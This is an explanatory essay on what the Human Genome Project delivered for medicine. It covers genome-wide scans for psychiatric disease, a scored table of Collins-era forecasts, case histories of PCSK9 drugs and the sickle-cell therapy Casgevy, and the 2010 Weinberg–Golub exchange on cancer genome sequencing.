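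Schizophrenia scans also found more regions as they included more patients, from 108 regions with about 37,000 patients in 2014 to 287 with about 77,000 in 2022. Huang (2025), in *Contribution of common and rare variants to schizophrenia risk*, reported 461 regions from about 108,000 patients. *Biological insights into schizophrenia from ancestrally diverse populations* (2026) adds more than 100 regions to the previous catalogue, though some of these may be on Huang's list too. *Analyses of GWAS and Sub‐Threshold Loci* reports that, of the 52 new regions found between two of the earlier scans, 28 had just missed the significance threshold the first time.

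Results from whole-genome scans have mostly proved easier to replicate than those of candidate-gene studies. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?*, written when there had been about 190 scans, predicted that they would be just as hard to replicate. *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals* follows up 6,289 variants from earlier scans of nine traits, and 85 percent replicated. The rate was 94 percent or higher for traits such as blood pressure and coronary artery disease, but only 56 percent for asthma and 53 percent for eczema. Many of the variants are close together and tend to be inherited together, so these were not 6,289 independent tests. In *LabWAS*, a study of laboratory measurements such as blood sugar, the replication rate was 75 percent, and the failures seemed to come mainly from low statistical power.

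### Statistics or hypotheses?

The candidate-gene studies were small and used a loose threshold, so their failure does not show that starting with a hypothesis is a mistake. Small scans failed too, though they found nothing instead of reporting genes that didn't matter. The successful scans were enormous and used a strict threshold. A candidate-gene study with 100,000 participants and a strict threshold would also have been trustworthy.

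But the choice of method affected the statistics. A laboratory that tested one gene, for a good biological reason, could treat its work as a single test and use the ordinary significance threshold. Nobody counted the thousands of tests in other laboratories. Researchers who ran a whole-genome scan had done all the tests themselves, so they could not overlook them.

Keller's group also compared the 18 chosen genes with other genes, a test that doesn't depend on where the significance threshold is set. As a set, the chosen genes were no more strongly associated with depression than the others. Choosing genes based on decades of theory about the chemistry of depression had apparently worked no better than choosing them at random.

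One of the 18 is a partial exception. *DRD2*, the gene for a dopamine receptor, had the strongest association of any gene in the 2025 depression scan. By the same method, 1,568 of 18,737 genes were associated with depression, so 18 genes picked at random would probably include one or two of them, but would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the strongest. However, a different method slightly favored a neighboring gene, *NCAM1*, so *DRD2* may not be the gene responsible.

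Hypotheses worked much better where biologists understood the disease. HIV enters cells by attaching to the protein that *CCR5* encodes, and people who lack a working copy of the gene strongly resist infection. Few theories of depression were that specific. Franklin's argument about instruments also applies here. When laboratories could test only one gene at a time, they had to guess which one to test. The chips made this unnecessary before researchers had become good at choosing genes.

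### Regions, mechanisms and missing heritability

The scans reached large samples partly by accepting looser diagnoses. In the 2025 depression study, clinical interviews supplied only 4 percent of the effective sample, and most of the rest came from health records and people's own reports. Some geneticists have warned that these looser diagnoses pick up general distress as well as depression. The 2025 data are fairly reassuring, because 569 of the 570 regions found in people of European ancestry showed no clear difference between types of diagnosis.

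A more serious limitation is that a scan identifies a region, not a gene. Most of the linked variants lie outside coding DNA, so it is hard to tell which gene they affect. The researchers in the 2025 study tried several methods of identifying the affected genes. One, based on RNA, picked out 75 genes with high confidence, and another, based on proteins, picked out 10, none of which were among the 75.

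Scans also left much of the inheritance unexplained. Researchers estimate a trait's heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences, by measuring how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins. Iles (2008), in *What Can Genome-Wide Association Studies Tell Us*, noted that scans had so far explained little of the genetic variation in disease. The gap between what scans explained and the heritability estimates became known as missing heritability. Part of the gap arose because many real variants have effects too small to pass the threshold in samples of the size used. Statisticians can estimate how much all the common variants explain together, including those that don't pass, but a large gap remains.

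| | Heritability from twin and family studies | Explained by common variants together |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | About 37% | 8.4% |
| Schizophrenia | 60 to 80% | 23% |

The twin figures may be too high, and some of the remainder probably comes from rare variants, which the chips mostly miss. Rare variants can also point to a particular gene, since a mutation that cuts a protein short usually has its effect through that protein. Sealock, Dowd and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Rare Coding Variation Identifies New Genetic Contributors to Schizophrenia*, compared the coding DNA of 87,959 patients with that of 150,587 other people. They identified 16 genes at a strict threshold and another 24 at a looser one. They had not chosen any of these genes beforehand, but they relied on a theory about which kinds of mutation do damage.

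Working out what a gene does in the disease takes further experiments, and in schizophrenia researchers have got furthest with *C4A*, an immune gene in one of the regions found by the scans. *Molecular Signatures of Schizophrenia and Insights into Potential Biological Convergence* explains that differences between people in the structure of the DNA there change how active the gene is, and that the risk of schizophrenia varies with this activity. Biologists are testing the hypothesis that the gene affects how the brain removes connections between nerve cells during adolescence, as they would any other hypothesis about a mechanism.

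## Medical promises and medical results

Biologists linked *C4A* to schizophrenia in 2016, but the finding has not yet led to a treatment. The Human Genome Project's supporters had encouraged the public to expect faster results. In 1988 the National Research Council committee wrote that detailed maps "should quickly lead to major human health benefits" and that the project would allow "rapid progress" in diagnosing and ultimately controlling many diseases. It expected better prenatal diagnosis, closer monitoring of people with an inherited risk of cancer, and more scope for gene therapy. The committee set no dates, so it is hard to judge whether its promise was kept.

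### Promises with dates

On June 26, 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the sequence. He said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", according to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000). Craig Venter told the same audience that there was at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

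Francis Collins, who led the public project, was more willing to name a year. *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999) describes an imaginary medical visit in 2010. John is 23, smokes a pack a day and has high cholesterol, and his father died at 48. He gives a cheek swab for 15 genetic tests. His risk is 0.3 times the average for Alzheimer's disease, 2.5 times for coronary artery disease and 6 times for lung cancer. His doctor prescribes a drug regimen based on his DNA that lowers his coronary risk to normal, and plans yearly colonoscopies from the age of 45. John decides to stop smoking because of the lung cancer result.

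Collins knew of difficulties, and in the same lecture he discussed hemochromatosis, an inherited iron overload that doctors can treat by drawing blood. Doctors could not predict from a positive test what would happen to a patient, because some people with the mutations that cause the disease suffer severe organ damage and others have no detectable signs. The disease otherwise seemed ideal for mass testing, since it is common and a few mutations cause most cases.

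*Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins and McKusick, 2001) forecast that genetic risk prediction would reach mainstream medicine in "the next decade or so", with drugs designed from genomic knowledge soon after. A version for general readers, *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins, McKusick and Jegalian), added forecasts for 2020. Two staff members of the US genome program went further in Human Genome News' *Fast Forward to 2020* (2000), predicting that gene therapy would be routine and several hundred diseases curable. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions*, Collins also forecast an average lifespan of 90 years by 2030.

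In the table, "late" means a forecast has largely or partly come true since its target date, and "failed" means it has not come close.

| Forecast | Made by | Due | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes found for some of the most common illnesses | Collins and colleagues | 2005 to 2008 | Met |
| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | Collins, 2000 | 2010 | Met, mostly for single-gene conditions |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of them | Collins, 2000 | 2010 | Met |
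| Genetic testing of embryos widely available and fiercely debated | Collins, 2000 | 2010 | Met |
| US ban on genetic discrimination | Collins, 2000 | 2010 | Met in 2008 for jobs and health insurance, but not life insurance |
| Unequal access to genetic medicine | Collins, 2000 | 2010 | Met |
| Many primary-care providers beginning to practice genetic medicine | Collins, 2000 | 2010 | Failed |
| A battery of tests like John's, guiding prevention | Collins, 1999 | 2010 | Failed |
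| Genetic prediction of drug response standard for many drugs | Collins and colleagues | 2020 | Late, and still limited to some drugs |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness | Collins and colleagues | 2020 | Failed for these three |
| Molecular fingerprint of every tumor | Collins and colleagues | 2020 | Late, common in advanced cancers |
| Gene therapy routine, several hundred diseases curable | Human Genome News | 2020 | Failed |
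| Six times as many drugs as in 2000 | Human Genome News | 2020 | Failed |
| About 1,000 complete genomes of all kinds | Human Genome News | 2020 | Met many times over |
| Average lifespan of 90 | Collins | 2030 | Not yet due, but US life expectancy is about 79 |

Forecasters predicted progress in sequencing and gene discovery well, though sometimes too cautiously, but they predicted poorly how doctors would use the results. One reason is that they underestimated how many genes contribute to a disease. Collins and colleagues wrote that researchers expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to contribute to diabetes. A scan published in 2024 linked 611 regions of the genome to type 2 diabetes. When risk is spread across so many regions, a test of a few genes can't predict much about a patient's risk.

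### The ten-year reckonings

Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, reprinted the six forecasts for 2010 from an old slide and judged that all of them had come true, with caveats, but he did not assess the story of John. His judgment of the forecasts was generous. Most of them required only that something be available or that people argue about it, and the one about primary care is hard to reconcile with his admission in the same article that the project "has not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals".

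He called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" so far, and said in HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10* that most of the revolution lay 10 to 20 years ahead. LabOnline's *Daunting challenges ahead for genetics* quotes Venter's view that the next obstacle would be phenotypes (people's traits and illnesses), which he considered much harder to record and interpret than DNA.

Wade (2010) was harsher in the New York Times article *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, writing that the search for the genetic causes of common diseases was "almost back to square one". His best evidence was a study by Nina Paynter's group in Boston. Scans had linked 101 variants to heart disease, and the group tested them on 19,000 women followed for 12 years. The variants did not help predict who became ill, and asking about family history worked better. Wade also reported that some geneticists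 suspected many of the scans' findings were spurious.

Wade was right about cures, but the suspicion he reported has not held up, since most findings from the scans have replicated in later data. At the time, Cure Alzheimer's Fund's *Real progress IS being made* (2010) objected that he was too pessimistic about the search, though it conceded that the promised timeline might have been too optimistic.

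In a letter to the newspaper, Leon Rosenberg and Huntington Willard argued that scientific discoveries usually take 25 years or more to help patients, as vaccines, antibiotics and organ transplants had. Their argument is a reasonable defense of the science, but it does little to defend the promises, including the word "quickly," which a committee that included Rosenberg had used in 1988.

### The genomic bubble

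Evans, Meslin, Marteau and colleagues (2011), in *Deflating the Genomic Bubble*, argued that the problem was more fundamental than timing. They compared expectations for genomic medicine to a financial bubble, and blamed researchers who wanted grants, companies that sold tests, governments that wanted economic growth, and the press.

Most variants change a person's risk only slightly, and even a larger change may not matter. About 1 American in 1,000 develops Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. If a test puts someone's risk at 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000 instead, they and their doctor should do little differently. For very common diseases, everyone's risk is high, so exercise and a better diet are good advice whatever the test result.

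Evans and colleagues also doubted that genetic results would change people's habits. They pointed out that some changes could be for the worse, because for everyone who learns that their risk is above average, someone else learns that theirs is below it and may decide that smoking or overeating is safe. They wanted funders to reconsider the balance of spending between genomics and behavioral research.

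They still expected genomics to help soon with diagnosing single-gene disorders and choosing certain drugs. They also expected it to suggest new drug targets, though these would take much longer to lead to treatments. Their forecasts have proved more accurate than Collins's.

Michael Joyner, Nigel Paneth and John Ioannidis continued the criticism in *JAMA* in 2016. They argued that some big ideas in medical research, including genomic medicine, had become entrenched despite disappointing results, and that funders should judge them by their effect on public health. In *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, Joyner and Paneth returned to Collins's 1999 lecture and concluded that its predictions had not come true. They were right about the specific forecasts about John, but whether genomics as a whole has fallen short depends on the measure, because a treatment can transform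 a rare disease without visibly changing national death rates.

### Diagnosis, drug choice and risk scores

Diagnosis of rare disease is the clearest success. In 1988 geneticists knew the genes for fewer than 3 percent of inherited disorders. They have now linked nearly 5,000 genes to such disorders. In a British and Irish study published in 2023, researchers sequenced the exomes of 13,449 people, mostly children, with severe, unexplained developmental disorders, and about 41 percent received a diagnosis. In the pilot of England's 100,000 Genomes Project, which covered a broader mix of rare diseases, about 25 percent of patients received one. A quarter of those diagnoses immediately affected the care of the patient or a relative. For the others the benefit was mostly an end to years of tests, since most rare diseases still have no approved treatment.

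Pharmacogenetics, the use of genetic tests to choose a drug or dose, has had narrower success. Abacavir, an HIV drug, causes a dangerous allergic reaction in some patients, nearly all of whom carry a particular version of an immune gene, *HLA-B*. In a trial of almost 2,000 patients published in 2008, doctors tested one group for this version and did not give abacavir to carriers. No one in that group had a confirmed reaction, compared with 2.7 percent of patients treated without the test.

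It is less clear whether doctors should test many genes in every patient. A European trial with nearly 7,000 participants, published in 2023, used a panel of 12 genes to adjust prescriptions. Among patients whose results indicated a change, 21 percent of those whose doctors used the panel had a significant adverse reaction, compared with 28 percent of those who received standard care. However, the difference was about as large among patients whose results did not indicate a change. Doctors and patients knew who was in which group, so closer attention or different reporting may account for much of the benefit.

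For common diseases, researchers now combine many weak variants in a polygenic score. They multiply the number of copies a person has of each risk variant (0, 1 or 2) by the variant's effect size, then add up the results. Modern scores can use millions of variants, compared with Paynter's 101, and they do predict disease. In 2018 a group in Boston reported that, by its score for coronary disease, 8 percent of people had at least three times the risk of everyone else.

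Polygenic scores are of limited use for screening. In 2023 Aroon Hingorani and colleagues examined 926 published scores. If doctors set the cutoff so that only 5 percent of people who stay healthy count as high-risk, a typical coronary score identifies 12 percent of those who later fall ill. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 people will develop the disease. The score flags 120 of them, along with 450 of the 9,000 who will stay healthy. Someone with a positive result therefore has about a 21 percent chance of disease instead of 10 percent, which may be a good reason to start a statin, but the score misses the other 880 people who will develop the disease.

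Studies also give little support to the idea that genetic risk information would lead someone like John to quit smoking. A 2016 review of 18 studies, co-written by Theresa Marteau, found that this information had no clear effect on smoking, diet or exercise. It can still affect medical treatment, however. In an American trial with about 200 participants, people who learned their genetic risk of heart disease had lower cholesterol six months later than those who did not, mainly because more of them took statins.

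In Tech Brew's *The Human Genome Project's legacy is still yielding new advances*, Peter Donnelly, who runs a company that develops such scores, said that geneticists had for many years overstated the project's effect on health. He expected a very big impact "over the next five or 10 years".

### PCSK9, from families to drugs

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries cholesterol in the blood, and too much of it clogs arteries. Liver cells remove LDL from the blood with surface receptors. By the 1990s geneticists knew two genes whose mutations cause inherited high cholesterol, but some families had mutations in neither. In 1999 Catherine Boileau's group in Paris used linkage in such families to place a third gene on chromosome 1.

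In early 2003 Nabil Seidah's laboratory in Montreal described a new protein, found by searching sequence databases for relatives of known enzymes. Its gene, now called *PCSK9*, lay in the right region. Together, the two groups found mutations in the gene in the French families. Experiments in mice then showed that extra PCSK9 leaves the liver with fewer LDL receptors. The protein attaches to a receptor and makes the cell destroy it instead of reusing it.

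Jonathan Cohen and Helen Hobbs in Dallas reasoned that if too much PCSK9 activity raises cholesterol, a broken gene should lower it. They sequenced *PCSK9* in 128 people with very low LDL cholesterol and found two mutations that cut the protein short. About 2 percent of the Black participants in their population study carried one of these mutations, and their LDL was about 40 percent lower than that of other Black participants. In another group, followed for 15 years, Black carriers had 88 percent less coronary heart disease than noncarriers. Their laboratory also found a healthy woman with no working copy of the gene, which suggested that a drug could block the protein safely.

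Drug companies made antibodies that stop PCSK9 from attaching to the receptor, and American and European regulators approved two of them in 2015. In a trial of 27,564 patients with heart or artery disease, one antibody lowered LDL by 59 percent and major cardiovascular events by 15 percent over about two years. The reduction in events is much smaller than the 88 percent seen in people born with the mutations, probably in part because those people have low LDL all their lives, while patients start treatment when their arteries are already damaged. Newer drugs include a twice-yearly injection that stops the liver from making the protein, and a daily pill that more than halved LDL in trials reported in 2025. The same year, Verve Therapeutics reported that a single infusion of a gene editor aimed at *PCSK9* had lowered LDL by about half in a handful of patients.

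Hypotheses guided much of this work. Cohen and Hobbs tested a chosen gene, as did the candidate-gene studies of depression. Those studies failed, but Cohen and Hobbs succeeded because research on families had already shown that their gene mattered.

### BCL11A, from a scan to an edited cell

The sickle-cell therapy Casgevy began with an observation in 1948, when the pediatrician Janet Watson noticed that newborns with the sickle-cell trait had few sickled cells. She suggested that fetal hemoglobin protected them. Doctors later found that adult patients who keep making fetal hemoglobin have milder disease. For decades biologists looked for whatever shuts down its production after birth, and they looked mostly near the hemoglobin genes.

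In 2007 Swee Lay Thein's group in London scanned the genomes of 179 people who had unusually many or few red cells containing fetal hemoglobin. One of the strongest signals was on chromosome 2, in *BCL11A*, a gene that biologists had studied in white blood cells and lymphomas. The small scan worked because the variants have an exceptionally large effect, explaining about 15 percent of the differences between people in the number of these red cells. A scan of that size would have found nothing for depression. A scan in Sardinia soon confirmed the *BCL11A* result.

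An association alone did not show what *BCL11A* does. In 2008, Vijay Sankaran and Stuart Orkin in Boston reduced the gene's activity in developing human red cells, and the cells made more fetal hemoglobin. Orkin had served on the National Research Council committee 20 years earlier. In 2011, his laboratory largely corrected sickle-cell disease in mice by removing the gene from their blood-forming cells.

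Patients could not simply lose the gene, because other cells need it. The scan offered a way around this because its variants lay in an intron, and in 2013 Orkin's group showed that they were in a switch that works in developing red cells but not in white cells. The researchers then cut the switch at hundreds of places with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that uses a short RNA to guide an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, and found the few DNA letters that mattered most.

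To make Casgevy, technicians collect a patient's blood stem cells, cut the switch in them with CRISPR, and freeze them. Doctors clear the patient's bone marrow with chemotherapy, which can cause infertility, and then return the edited cells. In the main trial, 29 of 30 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Britain approved the treatment in November 2023 and the United States in December. The American list price is $2.2 million. Most people with the disease live in Africa, where very few hospitals could provide the treatment.

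On the day it approved Casgevy, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also approved Lyfgenia, which uses a virus to add a modified hemoglobin gene. Its designers relied on what biologists knew about hemoglobin before the genome project and did not need *BCL11A*. In its trial, 30 of 32 patients had no severe crises during the main follow-up period, though Lyfgenia carries a warning about blood cancer. Without the scan, patients would probably have had one gene therapy for sickle-cell disease instead of two.

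### Whether genetic evidence improves drug development

Eric Minikel, Matthew Nelson and colleagues (2024) compiled 29,476 pairings of a drug's target with a disease, and checked whether variation in the target's gene affects that disease or a similar one. About 7 percent of the pairings had this genetic support, and they were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to get from the first human trials to approval. If a drug without genetic support had a 10 percent chance of approval, one with it would have a 26 percent chance and would still usually fail.

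The figure does not mean that genetics suggested the successful targets. Statins, for example, were on the market 20 years before scans found variants in the gene for their target. Companies may also run better programs for diseases that biologists already understand. Still, the advantage is large, and it has grown since 2015, when Nelson's group estimated that genetic support would double the chance of success.

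Evidence from inherited disorders, in which a mutation clearly damages a known gene, raised the chance of success 3.7 times. Scans gave weaker support, especially when it was uncertain which gene a variant affected. The best evidence therefore came from the kind of disorder whose genes geneticists were already finding by linkage before the human genome was sequenced.

### Drugs for one patient

Sequencing has also made it possible to design a drug for a single person. In 2017 Timothy Yu's group in Boston sequenced the whole genome of Mila Makovec, a six-year-old with a fatal brain disease. Earlier tests had found only one of the two mutations needed to cause it. The other was an insertion of about 2,000 letters of DNA in an intron, where exome sequencing would normally miss it. The insertion disrupted the splicing of the gene's RNA, and within a year Yu's group had designed a short synthetic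 molecule to correct the splicing. Mila had fewer and shorter seizures on the drug, but it came too late to reverse the disease, and she died in 2021.

KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania in 2024 without a working version of CPS1, a liver enzyme that helps the body dispose of ammonia. About half of babies with the severe form of this deficiency die early. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru led a team that designed a gene editor to correct the single wrong letter in his DNA, tested it in cells and animals, and gave him the first dose in February 2025, when he was about six months old. After two more doses, he could eat more protein and needed less medication. Because he is one patient and doctors did not take a liver sample to count the corrected cells, nobody knows exactly how much the editing contributed.

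Companies cannot run a conventional trial for every mutation. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders described a way to approve treatments for specific mutations on evidence from a few patients, if the drug acts on the known cause of the disease. The Philadelphia team planned a trial for several related disorders in which much of the drug would stay the same and the part that finds the mutation would change.

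### What would have happened without the sequence

Medicine could gain a great deal from linkage alone, as cystic fibrosis shows. Collins's laboratory and others found the gene in 1989, before the HGP began. Drug companies then screened large numbers of compounds for any that would help the faulty protein work. The first such drug arrived in 2012 for a small group of patients. In 2019, 30 years after the gene was found, American regulators approved a combination suitable for about 90 percent of patients, which is among the best results of genetic medicine.

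Linkage analysis kept improving as the maps did. Collins and colleagues report that by 1990 geneticists had found fewer than 10 disease genes from their position in the genome, and by 1997 more than 100, when very little of the human genome had been sequenced. The HGP deserves much of the credit because it paid for the maps, though many of its critics had wanted the maps too.

| Result | How researchers found the gene or variants | Did it depend on the whole sequence? |
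|---|---|---|
| Cystic fibrosis drugs | Linkage in families | No |
| Test for abacavir | Tests of chosen immune genes | No |
| PCSK9 drugs | Linkage, a database search, then sequencing one gene | No, though sequence data saved time |
| Diagnosis by exome | Comparison with the reference genome | Yes |
| Polygenic scores | Genome-wide scans | Yes |
| Casgevy | Genome-wide scan | Yes, for the choice of target |

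The sequence's most reliable contribution was to speed up the search for disease genes. Collins said at the *White House Press Briefing* (2000) that finding the cystic fibrosis gene had taken about 10 years and perhaps 100 investigators, and that one postdoctoral researcher could now do it in a couple of weeks. By 2010 he put the time at a few days. Both estimates assume that someone has already collected DNA from the right families.

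Collins's favorite example of a discovery that needed a scan is less clear-cut than he suggested. He wrote in *A genome story* that nobody had suspected the gene for complement factor H, an immune protein, before a 2005 scan linked it to macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. But Gregory Hageman's group had already found related immune proteins in the deposits that form in patients' eyes, so it tested the factor H gene and reported the same link that year. *BCL11A* is a better example, because its known role gave biologists no reason to connect it with hemoglobin.

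Without the HGP, even the results that depended on the sequence might still have come, but later. If ordinary grants had produced the sequence as slowly as the National Research Council committee expected, Thein could not have run her scan in 2007, and Casgevy would probably still be in development.

Gene editing also gave researchers a new reason to want the whole sequence. The RNA that guides an editor can match DNA in more than one place, and a cut in the wrong gene might cause cancer. The developers of Casgevy and of KJ's treatment therefore searched the entire reference genome for similar sequences and tested the most likely ones in cells. If they had only had a catalogue of genes to search, they would have missed most of the possible sites.

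## Hypotheses first or data first: the 2010 exchange over cancer genomics

By 2010 several large projects were comparing the DNA of tumors with a reference sequence, as Renato Dulbecco had proposed in 1986. That spring *Nature* marked ten years since the first draft of the human genome with two short opinion articles about these projects. Robert Weinberg, who in 1987 had opposed sequencing the whole genome, wrote "Hypotheses first", and Todd Golub of the Broad Institute, a genomics center, wrote "Data first".

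### The two articles

Weinberg, who had earlier objected to the Human Genome Project, now called its successes "indisputable", because tens of thousands of research programs had benefited from the sequence. He also praised surveys of gene activity, which had shown that some cancers that doctors treated as one disease were really several. Golub had helped to pioneer these surveys.

Weinberg complained about tumor sequencing. Sequencing had turned up several new cancer genes, such as *BRAF*, *IDH1* and *IDH2*, and a general measure of how unstable tumor DNA is, but it had not settled how many mutations it takes to make a tumor. Each new idea had cost a great deal, though he expected the price to fall. He thought even less of some biologists' wiring diagrams of all the signaling proteins in a cell, which critics called "hairballs". He wrote that these diagrams had explained little about why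 cells behave as they do.

He then asked whether it was worth "extinguishing 20 or 30 small-scale, hypothesis-driven projects" to make room for a large one. He warned that small laboratories had become so hard to fund that bright young people were staying away, and that this would harm biology for a generation. He gave no figures for the spending or the careers.

Golub wrote that half a million Americans were still dying of cancer every year after decades of research, in a sentence quoted by a student's blog post, *Out with the old, in with the new* (2010). He argued that large surveys had led to advances that hypothesis-driven research could not have made. The ecologist Karl Cottenie singled out his claim that without comprehensive data on cancer genomes it would be difficult to "distinguish signal from noise".

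The reasoning behind that claim is statistical. A tumor can carry thousands of mutations. A few of them, the drivers, help it grow, and the rest are passengers that happened to be in the cell. Nobody can tell them apart by sequencing one tumor. But passengers occur more or less at random, so a gene with mutations in many patients' tumors is probably a driver. To see the pattern, researchers have to sequence many tumors, and they will miss any gene they leave out.

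One of Golub's examples was imatinib (Glivec), a drug that turned chronic myeloid leukemia from a fatal disease into a manageable one. Its history supports both sides of the exchange. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia saw an unusually small chromosome in leukemia cells under a microscope, which no theory had predicted. Biologists then spent 25 years working out that the chromosome joins two genes into one, which makes an overactive enzyme, and chemists designed imatinib to block that enzyme. American regulators approved the drug in 2001, years before anyone sequenced a whole tumor genome.

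Neither author made a dated forecast, but their articles imply several predictions:

- Sequencing more tumors would separate drivers from passengers (Golub).
- It would find targets that nobody would have guessed, and drugs would follow (Golub).
- It would add few major insights for its cost, and the number of mutations a tumor needs might stay unsettled (Weinberg).
- Large projects would squeeze out small ones (Weinberg).

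### More tumors, more false drivers

The largest test was The Cancer Genome Atlas, which the NIH began in 2006 with a $100 million pilot on brain, lung and ovarian cancer. By 2016 it had covered 33 types of cancer and more than 11,000 samples, comparing each tumor with healthy tissue from the same patient.

At first, Golub's prediction failed badly. In *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*, Plutynski recounts that the lists of supposed drivers grew longer as researchers added tumors. An analysis of 178 lung tumors identified 450 genes as significant, including some for smell receptors and one for titin, a huge muscle protein. Titin's gene is so long that it collects mutations in almost any cancer.

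The analysts had assumed an average mutation rate, but some genes mutate more often than others for reasons unrelated to cancer. Suppose that tumors have an average of 10 mutations per million letters, and that a harmless gene with 1,500 coding letters mutates at twice that rate. In 100 tumors, the analysts would expect 1.5 mutations in this gene and find about 3. A count that high would occur by chance 19 percent of the time. In 2,000 tumors, they would expect 30 and find about 60, which would occur by chance about once in a million times. Adding tumors therefore makes the analysts more certain of the wrong conclusion, that the gene drives cancer.

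In 2013 Michael Lawrence and his colleagues at the Broad Institute gave each gene its own expected mutation rate, based partly on how active the gene is and how late a dividing cell copies it. This correction cut the list of suspected cancer genes in a set of lung tumors from 450 to 11, nearly all of them plausible.

Cottenie had objected that Golub could not speak of a "signal" without already having a hypothesis. The lung tumor data support a narrower version of this objection. The analysts did not need to guess which genes cause cancer, but they did need a theory of the noise, that is, of how mutations arise. They could hardly have worked it out beforehand, because only sequencing showed how much mutation rates vary. Average rates differ as much as a thousandfold between types of cancer.

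Timothy Ley's group at Washington University in St. Louis had a similar surprise with leukemia. The group had expected very few mutations to be present in every cancer cell, but the second patient's genome had more than 500. Ley considered three explanations. The mutations might all have occurred at once in a single cell, or the cancer might have needed all 500 to develop. Or they might have built up harmlessly in a blood stem cell over the patient's life, until one more mutation turned it cancerous and its descendants inherited them all. If so, healthy stem cells should carry more mutations in older people, and in 2012 the group reported that they do. Nobody had a hypothesis when the sequencing began, but the data suggested one that the laboratory could test.

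### How many mutations make a tumor

Biologists had an answer to Weinberg's question before they could sequence tumors. If a cancer needs *k* rare mutations and each is equally likely to happen in any year, the chance of having a given one by age *t* is proportional to *t*, and the chance of having them all is proportional to *tᵏ*. New cases at age *t* should therefore rise as *tᵏ⁻¹*. In the 1950s Peter Armitage and Richard Doll found that deaths from several common cancers rose with about the sixth power of age (doubling the age multiplied the rate by about 64), which implies that *k* is about seven. Later experiments suggested that turning a normal human cell cancerous requires altering at least five or six genes. According to Ley, researchers started the genome work expecting five to eight major mutations for each type of cancer.

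*Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues* (2017) explains why thousands of sequenced tumors had not settled the matter. Even in a known cancer gene, some mutations are passengers, and some drivers lie in genes that nobody has yet identified as cancer genes. The paper used silent mutations, which do not change a protein, to estimate how many protein-altering mutations would occur by chance. If the silent mutations in a set of genes predict 200 protein-altering ones and the tumors have 300, the ratio ω is 1.5, and the share of protein-altering mutations that are drivers is (ω − 1)/ω, or one-third. This gives the total number of drivers, 100, but does not show which mutations they are. The average was about four per tumor, ranging from fewer than one in thyroid and testicular cancer to more than ten in colorectal cancer.

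An international project then searched whole tumor genomes, including non-coding DNA. In *Pan-cancer analysis of whole genomes*, Aaltonen, Abascal and colleagues (2020) examined 2,658 tumors of 38 types and found an average of four or five drivers per tumor, though they found none in about 5 percent of tumors. Non-coding drivers were rare, apart from those in a switch next to *TERT*, a gene that helps cells keep dividing. Sequencing only the genes would therefore have missed a smaller share of cancer drivers than of the variants linked to common diseases.

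Vyatkin, Otnyukov and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive patient-level classification and quantification of driver events in TCGA PanCanAtlas cohorts*, found an average of 12 driver events per patient. About half of these were gains or losses of whole chromosomes or chromosome arms, so most of the disagreement is about what to count. Weinberg was right in 2010 that sequencing had not produced a consensus, and there still isn't a complete one. But the average for smaller mutations is close to what age statistics and laboratory experiments had suggested. The surveys also revealed large differences between cancers, which those methods had mostly missed.

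### Whether the list of cancer genes is complete

Weinberg's count of "several" new cancer genes was soon out of date. In *Lessons from the Cancer Genome*, Garraway and Lander (2013) counted scores of them, many involved in processes that biologists had not known to cause cancer, such as RNA splicing. His list was incomplete even in 2010. In a reply that April, *The value of cancer genomics* (2010), the biologist Keith Robison pointed to a rare ovarian cancer, granulosa cell tumor. A Canadian group had identified a gene for it in 2009 with very little sequencing. The group sequenced RNA from four of these tumors, found the same mutation in all of them, and then found it in 86 of 89 others.

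In 2014 Lawrence's group combined 4,742 tumors of 21 types, searched them for driver genes, and repeated the search on smaller and smaller samples. Adding tumors no longer revealed more drivers mutated in at least 20 percent of a cancer's patients, but it still revealed rarer ones. The group estimated that a nearly complete list would take 600 to 5,000 tumors of each type, compared with the 500 the Atlas had aimed for. Cancers with many passenger mutations would need the most.

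*Analysis of 10,478 cancer genomes identifies candidate driver genes* (2024), based on British patients, supports this estimate. It lists 330 candidate genes, including 74 not previously linked to any cancer. Of its 770 gene and cancer-type pairings, 326 had not appeared in the main earlier catalogues. But it recovered only 61 percent of the drivers in those catalogues, and fewer than 20 percent of those for liver and stomach cancer. Small samples may explain the gaps, but some of the earlier entries may be wrong. Plutynski cites an argument that the false positive rate in the Atlas's original papers may have been as high as 40 percent.

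### From BRAF and IDH to drugs

The discovery that *BRAF* is a cancer gene came from a systematic survey that began with a hypothesis. Around 2000 the Sanger Institute in England set out to screen the whole genome for cancer mutations, starting with signaling pathways already known to contain a cancer gene. One was the pathway of *RAS*, the gene in which Weinberg's laboratory and others had found the first cancer-causing mutation in a human tumor in 1982. The BRAF protein acts just after RAS in this pathway. In 2002 the Sanger group reported *BRAF* mutations in about two-thirds of melanomas.

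*IDH1* is a better example for Golub. In 2008 a group at Johns Hopkins University sequenced more than 20,000 genes in 22 glioblastomas, the most common malignant brain tumor in adults, and found *IDH1* mutations in 12 percent of patients. The Atlas published its own study of glioblastoma the same year. It had sequenced more tumors but only about 600 genes, which its planners had chosen for their suspected role in cancer. They did not include *IDH1* because it encodes an ordinary metabolic enzyme, so the Atlas missed the mutations. The Johns Hopkins group found them with fewer tumors because it had not limited its search to likely genes.

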